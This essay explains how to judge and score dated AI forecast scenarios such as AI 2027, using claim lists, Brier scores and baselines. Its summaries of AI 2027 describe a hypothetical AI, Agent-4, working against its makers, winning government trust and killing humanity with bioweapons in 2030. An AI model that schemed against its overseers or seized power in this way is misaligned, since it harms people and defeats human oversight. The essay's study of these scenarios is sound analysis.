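# How to judge AI scenarios that carry dates, and what their misses do to trust

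## What dated AI scenarios are and which ones matter

A dated scenario is a connected story about the future that attaches events to particular months or years. Several people have written such stories about AI since 2021. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes an American company that automates its own research during 2027 and ends the year with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, a successor of that AI kills humanity in 2030.

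Dates make an AI scenario easy to remember and easy to hold against its writers. How can anyone tell whether such a scenario was right when it makes many claims, some of which may come true late or only in part? And how does a scenario that seems to have been wrong affect trust in later warnings about AI?

### How a story differs from a forecast or a survey

Most predictions are narrower than scenarios. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, described the usual kind as one event, a date and a probability. For example, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimates when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, only much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median, the year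 by which he gave the event a 50% chance of happening, was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2040. These figures show how unsure the two forecasters were, but they don't cover which company gets there, whether a rival steals the system or what the government does next.

A story has to commit to one course of events. *AI 2027* puts the superhuman coder in March 2027, earlier than either forecaster's median, and follows a single path from there. The extra detail lowers the chance that the whole story is true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening provided the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Kokotajlo told Collier that a fleshed-out story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, and that its writer is bound to get a lot wrong.

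A survey of experts asks many people the same question and reports the median answer and the spread. Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement includes something like a very small survey, in which three professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a combined median of 2033 for the superhuman coder, with a range from 2027 to beyond 2050. Surveys are good at showing how much informed people disagree. But the median doesn't have to match any single scenario, because two respondents may both answer 2033 when one expects chip production to hold AI back and the other expects trouble with the algorithms.

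### Four scenarios

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), the oldest of the four texts that matter here, appeared on the online forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo wrote a short history of 2022, then wrote each following year through 2026 by taking the previous years as given. In the story, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train by 2023. In 2024 the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. In 2025 AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. In 2026 AI assistants finally do useful economic work, while AI-powered propaganda and censorship split the internet into ideological territories. The story stops there. Kokotajlo later explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027, and that he found this difficult and confusing to write. The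 text is useful now because nearly all its dates have passed. Collier called its predictions "frighteningly accurate", and this reputation brought the sequel an audience.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, released *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. The essay has five chapters and 165 pages, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). It argues from trend lines, while the other three scenarios tell a story year by year or month by month. Its main dated claim is that AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, defined AGI as AI that can carry out complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Aschenbrenner's own standard was a model that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

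Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) gives his reasoning in the abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford. The computing power behind leading models and the efficiency of algorithms each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, so together they give a tenfold gain each year. Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", meaning changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to act by itself. By his comparison, such gains had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in four years, and he expected another jump of that size. His essay fits the definition of a dated scenario only loosely, but it belongs here because it linked AGI to the year 2027 ten months before *AI 2027* did.

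Kokotajlo's sequel took longer than he had planned. OpenAI hired him about a year after the 2021 post, which limited what he could publish, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote it with him. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a future crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* is a website with a narrative, running statistics and several research supplements. The narrative's early chapters each cover several months, and from January 2027 it goes month by month.

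*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for the leading American developer, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2026, OpenBrain's own AI lets it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise could. China begins to nationalize its AI research in the middle of that year and steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. OpenBrain automates coding in March. By autumn, a newer system, Agent-4, is working against the people who made it. A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using the system. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, the AI wins the government's trust, and in 2030 it releases biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States merges its leading projects, brings in outside researchers, and builds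 a superintelligence that obeys a small group of executives and officials.

The same organization, the AI Futures Project, published the newest text, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Without decisive action by the two governments, it would have arrived in 2030, so the year in the title depends on a political choice. The agreement depends on making all AI research public so that countries can see what others are doing and enforce limits. This openness also lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Outside the story, *AI 2040* forecasts that AI companies will probably build systems smarter than humans within one to ten years.

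### The terms and dates in AI 2027

*AI 2027* uses "AGI" in roughly Kannegieter's sense, but its timetable is based on four narrower milestones. Another supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), defines them.

Coding automation comes first, and it is complete when a company has a superhuman coder. Under the formal definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. Each agent must finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that coding would then go about a hundred times faster, but they expected progress in algorithms to speed up only about fivefold. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

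"Takeoff" is the period between the superhuman coder and AI far beyond human ability. The idea is that AI improves the software that produces better AI, which then improves the software faster. To estimate how long takeoff would last, Kokotajlo and Lifland first asked how long human researchers alone, with a fixed stock of hardware, would need to get from one milestone to the next. They then ran a simulation that shortened this time according to how much the AI available at each point would speed up the work. For the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, their median estimate for humans alone was 19 years. They expected AI to multiply the pace of software progress by 25 at the start of that step and by 250 at the end, which reduced the 19 years to about four months.

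The last milestone, superintelligence, requires an AI to outdo the best human professional in every cognitive field by twice as much as that professional outdoes the median one.

| Milestone | Short definition | Date in the story (race ending) | Forecast if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027: median and 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | Assumed |
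| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the best human AI researcher's whole job | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

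Even assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, the ranges in the last column widen quickly, and the one in the final row covers most of a century. The story's date for superintelligence is also four months earlier than the median in its own supplement.

As of December 2026, every date in the table lies ahead. The central events of *AI 2027* fall in 2027, so nobody can yet call them right or wrong, though the chapters on 2025 and 2026 can already be judged. Kokotajlo and colleagues were not confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. They explained in a November 2025 note that it was their modal (single most likely) year for AGI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten had told readers at the launch to think of the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves about a one in five chance of events moving faster still. AI Futures Project's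 *AI Futures Model* (2025) later put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had.

### Forecast misses, false alarms and unwarned events

People mean several things when they call a prediction "wrong". For example, a town's flood office might warn on Monday that the river will rise a metre over its banks on Tuesday.

If Tuesday passes and the river stays where it is, the office has raised a false alarm: it warned of an event that did not happen in the stated period. If the river floods on Tuesday but rises only 30 centimetres, there was no false alarm, since the flood came. There was a forecast miss, a stated claim about the future that turned out wrong in substance, size or date. And if the river floods one night the following month, when the office has issued no warning at all, the town has suffered an unwarned event. (Weather researchers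 call this last case a "miss", which invites confusion.)

A flood warning is hard to judge if it names Tuesday and the flood comes on Thursday. The date was wrong, so the warning was a false alarm by the strict definition, but it still helped a family that carried its furniture upstairs on Monday and left it there.

A false alarm is a forecast miss where the forecast was also a warning, and many missed forecasts were not warnings. Kokotajlo's 2021 story has the chip shortage easing in 2024. It did not ease that year, but nobody had taken precautions because of that forecast. The main dates in *AI 2027* are different because they are tied to a catastrophe. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the timetable will have missed, and readers who took the year as a warning will probably count a false alarm as well. If superintelligence then arrives in 2029, those readers will be in the same position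 as the town on Thursday.

Kokotajlo and colleagues included a version of this problem in the race ending of *AI 2027*. At the end of 2027, people in the story remember earlier fears about bioweapons made with AI, mass disinformation and stock market crashes. None of these happened, so they discount the new warnings. By 2028 AI safety researchers are "the butt of jokes", and some admit they were wrong. But the danger is real, and the AI attacks two years later. A plot is not evidence about how people behave, but this one shows that the writers had thought about the harm that repeated failed warnings might do.

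## Predictions and planning tools need different tests

Many dated scenarios were written to prepare an organization for several possible futures, or to argue for one future over the rest, rather than to predict. A wrong date matters much less for either of those purposes. Judging a scenario by whether its dates were right assumes that it was meant as a prediction.

### Where scenario planning came from

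Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, began writing scenarios in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. Two nuclear powers had never fought each other, so he couldn't calculate a probability from past cases. Instead, he described step by step how a crisis might lead to an attack and what each side might do next. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as imagined sequences of events that draw attention to causes and to moments when somebody has to decide.

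Ted Newland and Pierre Wack developed the method at the oil company Shell around 1970. Wack had run planning at Shell's French company, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). Most companies at the time planned from forecasts. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalled that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that their errors became more frequent and sometimes enormous from the early 1970s.

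Shell's planners saw that the Gulf states were becoming the most powerful suppliers of oil. *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, published by Polytechnique Insights, explains that sellers could therefore soon dominate a market that buyers had controlled. The price would then depend on political choices in the producing countries as well as on reserves and drilling. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and by January the price had roughly quadrupled.

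Wack wanted to change how managers pictured the world when they made decisions, though people often retell the episode as a successful prediction. If the shock had come in 1976 instead, managers who had thought through a seller's market would still have gained from the exercise.

*Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) also separates scenarios from forecasts that merely come with alternative numbers. The article's example of the latter is an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel in 2010, which includes no account of how the world would get to either price. (Oil averaged about $80 that year.)

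### What will happen, what can happen and how to reach a target

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how to reach a chosen target. *Scenario methods* lists the two types in each category. The examples below use a hypothetical government worried about AI and jobs.

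| Category | Type | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the likeliest developments unfold? | How many office jobs AI will replace by 2030 |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if a particular event occurs? | How many it will replace if the price of AI falls by nine-tenths |
| Exploratory | External | What can happen outside the user's control? | AI progress stalls, continues or speeds up |
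| Exploratory | Strategic | What can happen if the user acts in a certain way? | The government taxes AI labour in each of those worlds |
| Normative | Preserving | How can the user reach a target within existing arrangements? | Retraining and wage subsidies keep unemployment below 6% |
| Normative | Transforming | How can the user reach a target that existing arrangements block? | A public dividend replaces wages as most people's main income |

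Exploratory and normative scenarios are both planning scenarios, because their writers don't claim that the story is the likeliest one.

The British government has published exploratory scenarios about AI, most recently in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). For the original set, in 2023, officials chose five important uncertainties, such as how fast AI would improve and how much countries would cooperate. They gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the combinations that made no sense, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. The 2026 update has six uncertainties and again has five scenarios, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a runaway acceleration. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and consider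 how well it would work.

The Government Office for Science says that these five scenarios are not predictions and that their likelihood is outside the scope of its work. But in its key findings it also forecasts that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" and that by 2030 AI systems will likely work with more autonomy than they do now. Anyone can check those two claims in 2030, whether or not the scenarios count as predictions.

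### One team, two purposes

On the opening page of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their best guess and wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They said it was not a recommendation. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they added that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. They said they were "emphatically" not doing this and hoped the events would not happen.

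Still, parts of the text help with planning. The team finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview for a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said the team wanted to see what success would require and worried that a single ending would make it look too confident. The team also tried to write an ending in which humanity gets more than a few months to make AI safe, but could not find a version of world politics that seemed realistic. That finding is useful to planners even if every date in the story is wrong.

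Lifland pointed out in the AXRP interview that a writer who picks the most likely event at every step ends up with a story that is too calm. If each month has a 3% chance of some very strange event, the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. A realistic story therefore needs some events that are individually unlikely. Lifland said that the team tried to present what it thought most likely on the main points, such as timing, government involvement and whether the AI would turn against people, and then filled in details that it did not expect to come true. For example, he recalled giving the specific goals of the AI in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

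AI Futures Project stated the opposite purpose for *AI 2040: Plan A*: "It's what we think *should* happen, not what *will* happen." Scott Alexander, who helped write it, described it as a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The writers chose to have the United States make only good decisions, but other countries have to behave believably and will thwart American plans when they have a reason to.

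Plan A still contains many predictions. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) says the writers recommend that governments adopt the plan but predict the effects that would follow. The 2030 date for superintelligence without intervention is also a prediction. In a supplement, five authors put the odds of Plan A actually happening at 3–15% and those of a race at nearly full speed at 25–50%. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, give a range of 5–20%, but for Plan A "or something like it", which covers more outcomes. Lifland also estimated that if the United States attempted each course from early 2029, the world would have a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by hostile AI under Plan A and a 25% chance under the race.

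*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports that readers had trouble separating the wishes from the forecasts. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had helped critique the drafts, called the result an "optimistic forecast". One example is the year 2040, when people in the story hand much of their control over to AI. Ngo would prefer a slower handover and, according to the same post, so would the people who wrote the scenario. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that the story moves to superintelligence soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". If the AIs advised waiting until 2100, he wrote, people should wait. The 2040 in the title is therefore a weak test of the team's foresight, and the 2030 date is a much better one.

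### How to judge each kind

A predictive scenario should be more accurate than its baseline, a simple or rival forecast of the same events. Without that comparison, a forecaster can get credit for predicting things that everybody expected.

The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, of the longest software tasks that leading AI can finish alone about half the time. The length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A simple baseline forecast made in March 2024, assuming a doubling every seven months (roughly the long-run pace that METR later measured), would have given about 39 minutes for February 2026. A rival forecast of five hours would have been less than half the actual figure, but far closer than the baseline. A story with many claims needs scoring rules that combine results like this one.

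A reader judging a planning scenario should ask whether it is plausible and internally consistent, whether the set of scenarios covers the futures that matter for the decision, and whether the resulting plans work across them.

Plausibility depends largely on whether people in the story behave as they would in life. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests asking whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already taken the actions that serve them best. For instance, countries that sign a treaty to slow AI would probably look for ways around it. A reader commented on the post that some leaders act on impulse, so a story in which every government is rational may be less realistic. The two views are compatible if the writer gives a reason whenever somebody acts against their own interest.

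The team found an inconsistency in its own plan while writing it. In the draft, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but much of the technology for checking such an agreement did not exist yet. The team then added a crash programme to develop that technology. AI Futures Project reports that this changed the team's real policy priorities as well as the plot.

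Coverage requires a set of scenarios, because a single story, however careful, can't show how a plan would perform if events went differently. CFG, a European think tank, chose the five stories in *The future of AI* for their diversity as well as their plausibility, and they range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, seems to accept this need for variety. The day after its release, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, called for a large set of competing scenarios, including ones with an indefinite halt to frontier AI and a treaty that limits each country's stock of AI chips.

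The last criterion is how well the plans hold up across scenarios. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* notes that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but that most will work only in some. Planners then need to find out where a strategy fails and what could replace it. A company that signs a ten-year contract for computing power might do well if demand for AI keeps growing and go bankrupt if it stalls. A shorter contract might cost more each year but let the company survive in either case.

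These criteria are looser than comparing a prediction with what happened. Careful readers can disagree about whether a treaty is plausible, and later events may never settle the question. A planning scenario can also come true and still have been a poor tool, if the plan it encouraged would have failed under slightly different conditions.

### "It was only a scenario"

The looser standard is easy to abuse, because no scenario can fail if its writer can always say afterwards that it was only meant to provoke thought. The same writer can still accept praise for foresight if events match the story.

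Readers should judge a scenario's purpose by what its writers published before the events. *AI 2027* claimed predictive accuracy from the start, so its writers can't recast it as a planning exercise if 2027 ends without superintelligence. They can fairly point to the median forecasts with later dates that they published alongside the story. An explanation that first appeared in 2028 would deserve much less weight.

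The rule works best when readers apply it to each claim separately. If the United States and China sign no agreement in 2029, Plan A will not have made a false prediction, because its writers thought an agreement unlikely. They also forecast superintelligence by 2030 unless governments intervene decisively, and that claim can be tested. Readers can judge such forecasts despite a disclaimer on the front page, without treating the whole plan as a prediction.

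### Planning scenarios that people took for predictions

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution up to 2100. The book presented twelve runs with different assumptions. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how society worked, growth continued into the 21st century and then collapse followed. The researchers left the vertical scales off their graphs to direct readers to the general shape of the curves.

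Critics later mocked the book for predicting that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Those dates came from a table that showed how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. The same table showed oil lasting about 30 years longer if reserves were five times as large. In *The field of scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo attribute much of the later distrust to this kind of misreading. They describe the book's results as showing where the world was heading if nothing profound changed, and think its main achievement was to start a debate.

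But a claim about where the world is heading if nothing changes is a conditional forecast, and researchers have tested it. Graham Turner (2008) compared three of the runs with data for 1970–2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington (2021) used four runs from a later version of the model. The data came closest to the run with twice the original resources, which ends in collapse, and the run with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. Both comparisons mainly test the decades of growth, when the runs still look much alike. They therefore give some support to the model's account of growth but very little to its account of collapse, which made the book famous.

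Climate researchers had similar trouble with RCP8.5, one of four greenhouse gas pathways they developed around 2011 so that climate models could use the same inputs. It was near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy, but many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it were a prediction. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in a *Nature* article, *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020), that the pathway required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. They estimated that existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by then, compared with about 5°C under RCP8.5.

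Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of RCP8.5, so the scenario was useful for studying the decades up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters answered that this match depended largely on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were following a lower path. Even a perfect match up to 2020 would be weak evidence about coal use in 2100.

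The history of RCP8.5 also shows that judging a scenario by its writers' words can be difficult. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed the pathway, used the phrase "business as usual" in 2011, although researchers had attached no likelihood to any of the four pathways. When the original wording is ambiguous, the writers share responsibility for the misreading.

Hausfather and Peters wanted climate scenarios to come with likelihoods, which reopened an old dispute. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a set of emissions scenarios in 2000 without probabilities. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, argued in 2001 that policymakers would then estimate the probabilities themselves, with less knowledge than the experts. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future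 emissions depend on human choices, so nobody can estimate their odds as one would for a physical quantity. In 2021 the IPCC took a middle course and called the likelihood of emissions as high as RCP8.5 low, without giving a number.

People who write AI scenarios have split in the same way. The Government Office for Science declines to give odds, while the AI Futures Project publishes them. Which is better depends on the decision. An official doesn't need to know a scenario's probability to use it to check whether hospitals could survive a severe cyberattack by AI. But dividing a fixed budget between that danger and retraining for displaced workers requires at least rough odds, and Schneider's warning applies there.

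### Imagining a future makes it seem likelier

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades testing political experts' forecasts, found that scenario exercises can make people's probability estimates inconsistent. In experiments he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists estimated the chances of different futures for Canada, including Quebec's secession, and for Japan. They then worked through detailed stories of how each future might come about and estimated again. They raised their estimates for so many outcomes that the chances of mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%.

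For example, an expert might give three possible futures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After an afternoon of storytelling, the same expert might give 55%, 40% and 35%, which add up to 130%. Each figure seems reasonable alone because the expert can now picture a route to each outcome.

The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but they could also imagine more ways for the world to change. Tetlock's experiments are only indirect evidence about people who read a finished AI scenario, because the experiments concerned politics and the experts worked through the stories themselves.

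AI Futures Project warns in a footnote that writers may overestimate a scenario's likelihood because they have pictured it in such detail. Its odds for Plan A have some protection against this because they belong to a list of rival plans that includes an "Other" category. As long as each author's figures add up to 100%, raising the odds of one plan means lowering the odds of another. Odds that add up to 100% can still be wrong, though, and the team had spent most of the previous year imagining Plan A.

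## Breaking a story into claims and scoring them

"Did the story come true?" is a poor question to ask about a dated scenario, because the answer is nearly always no. The chance that claims A and B both hold follows the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The chance that two claims are both true can't be higher than the chance of either one alone, and the chance that every claim in a scenario is true usually shrinks with each claim added. Ten independent claims at 80% each have only about an 11% chance of all coming true. But on average eight of those ten should come true, so a writer who gets eight right has done as well as expected.

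Scott Alexander introduced *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten by praising Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right," but then qualified the claim. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, whereas the scenario had predicted mid-2024, and AI beat people at Diplomacy about three years earlier than predicted. Readers need a list of the scenario's claims to judge how much of the praise is fair.

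Extra detail often makes a story seem more likely than it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in a 1983 paper that drew on the answers of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. The invasion gave people a reason to expect the suspension. Each person saw only one version, so nobody knowingly contradicted themselves. Readers of an AI scenario also see only one version.

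### From a story to a list of claims

A grader first lists every statement that could turn out false. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) takes 35 claims from Kokotajlo's chapters on 2022 to 2024. Some sentences contain several claims. For example, Kokotajlo writes in one sentence that the largest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use up a large share of Nvidia's chips. Graded as a single claim, that sentence fails if any of its four parts is wrong, whereas it could still score three out of four if each part is graded separately.

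The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, lost credit this way when it predicted a backlash against data centers in the United States. Opposition to them did become a campaign issue, but the report's *The Calls We Got Right* gave the forecast only a partial grade because it also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results.

The grader should also check that the scenario made the claim. When a writer on the blog Second Thoughts cited a remark that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared, Kokotajlo replied that the remark was about his 2021 scenario. *AI 2027* depicts hardly any propaganda up to mid-2026.

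Next, the grader has to decide what would count as true, ideally before the outcome is known. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had doubted that AI would play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her August review of her forecasts, describes two results. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May after months of play and about 112,000 steps. Claude Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from a child's time. She therefore considers the forecast already wrong. The May result alone would have left room for argument, because "as well as" could mean finishing the game or finishing it in a reasonable time.

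Numerical claims need the same care, because a score can depend on who runs the test. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. Forecasters in a 2025 survey saw a starting score of about 24% on it, from OpenAI's own tests of its model o3. But Epoch AI, the research organization that maintains the benchmark, never measured the same model above about 19%, and the forecasts were to be judged by Epoch's results.

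Claims that were already true at publication should be left out of the score. The AI Futures Project admits in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that one long passage of the story, on how companies train a model to follow a written specification, was accurate when it appeared. Counting it would raise the score without showing foresight.

The grader of the 2021 scenario kept easy claims but gave them less weight. The grader scored each claim from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 ("already generally known") to 5 (a prediction with no trend behind it) for difficulty, then multiplied the two scores. A correct bold claim could score ten points and a correct obvious one only two. The weakness is that a wrong claim scores zero however bold it is. Someone who makes difficulty-5 claims with a 30% chance of being right will average three points per claim, more than the two points for stating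 the obvious and always being right.

### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score removes that advantage by penalizing overconfidence. For a single claim, it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a grader averages the scores over many claims.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance and it does not happen. The score is (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. A newspaper headline that reported the forecast as a certainty would score (1 − 0)² = 1. If the event does happen, the forecaster scores 0.36 and the headline scores a perfect 0. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

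Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 40% should expect a score of 0.24 if they say 40% and 0.60 if they say 100%.

Epoch AI's survey included some questions that suit this method. The median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' cybersecurity risk in 2025, 65% for the risk from models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category. Three questions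 are far too few to judge any forecaster.

A percentage in a forecast is not always the probability that something will happen. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters called LEAP, reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked them what share of the panel would later say that this scenario best fitted what had happened. Someone could be nearly certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario and still put its probability well below 23%. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

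Most scenarios can't be given a Brier score because their writers don't attach probabilities to individual claims. The supplements to *AI 2027* give ranges for a few milestones, but the story states what companies and governments do without giving any odds. A grader could treat every claim as a forecast of 100%. Each miss would then score 1 and each hit 0, so the average Brier score would equal the share of claims that failed. Grading a scenario by its hit rate therefore treats the writer as having been certain of every claim.

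Outsiders sometimes supply the missing numbers. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, traders bet on five claims drawn from *AI 2027*. A copy of Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* from March 2026 shows these prices:

| Claim | Traders' probability |
|---|---|
| The leading company earns $45 billion in 2026 | 70% |
| The mainstream view of AI shifts from passing hype to the next big thing | 62% |
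| AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches | 48% |
| A public model with 10^27 operations of training by the end of 2025 | 28% |
| China nationalizes AI research | 9% |

The prices add up to 2.17, so the traders expected about two of the five claims to hold. If the claims were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 0.5%. Outside traders set these prices almost a year after publication, so we can't use them to judge how well the writers estimated their own uncertainty. The prices do show that claims from one story can range from likely to very unlikely, and a hit rate doesn't reflect that range.

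Forecasts of quantities can use ranges instead of single probabilities. Across many 80% ranges, about 80% should contain the true value. In Epoch AI's data, 87% of the ranges for a coding benchmark contained it, but only 58% of the ranges for AI companies' revenue did, so the forecasters were much too sure about revenue.

### Baselines and linked claims

A score means little without a baseline. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unusual events a 40% chance, and a baseline based on how often such events happen gives each 10%. If three of them happen, the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.22 and the baseline's is 0.25, so the forecaster does better, since lower scores are better. With only two, the baseline does better, by 0.17 to 0.20. One event changes which of them scores better, and most AI scenarios have too few settled claims to prevent this.

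Claims that rise and fall together make the problem worse. Seven of the 15 numerical claims that the AI Futures Project graded concern computing power, so the team averaged within each topic first and then across topics. There is a standard formula for how many independent results a group of n linked results is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between any two claims. If r were 0.5 for the seven claims about computing power, they would count as 7/4, or 1.75, independent claims.

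Links between claims also change the chance that the whole story is true. If ten claims each have an 80% chance and share a cause that makes them all true or all false, the chance that all ten are true is 80%, compared with about 11% if they were independent. Real scenarios fall between these two cases. Multiplying the chances of separate events can make a coherent story look less likely than it is, unless each chance already assumes that the earlier events happened.

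### How graders' choices change the verdict

Published gradings mostly sort claims into groups such as right, partly right and wrong. An independent tracker of *AI 2027* splits the story into 53 claims, and its maker reported results in April 2026. A scorecard from June 2026 grades eight predictions in *Situational Awareness*. The State of AI Report (2026) records 69 forecasts by its own editors. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers 11 of the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Each of these sets, like the 35 claims from 2021, can be counted strictly or generously.

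| Forecasts | Claims | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 53 | 14 confirmed (26%) | 27 of the 31 with a clear status confirmed, ahead or on track (87%) |
| *Situational Awareness* | 8 | 3 on track (38%) | 3 of the 4 with a clear status (75%) |
| *What 2026 looks like*, 2022–2024 | 35 | 19 fully right (54%) | 28 at least partly right (80%) |
| Yearly AI forecasts, 2018–2025 | 69 | 33 hits (48%) | 46 hits or partial hits (67%) |
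| "Loudest" predictions | 11 | 1 of 5 settled (20%) | 4 of 8 settled or on track (50%) |

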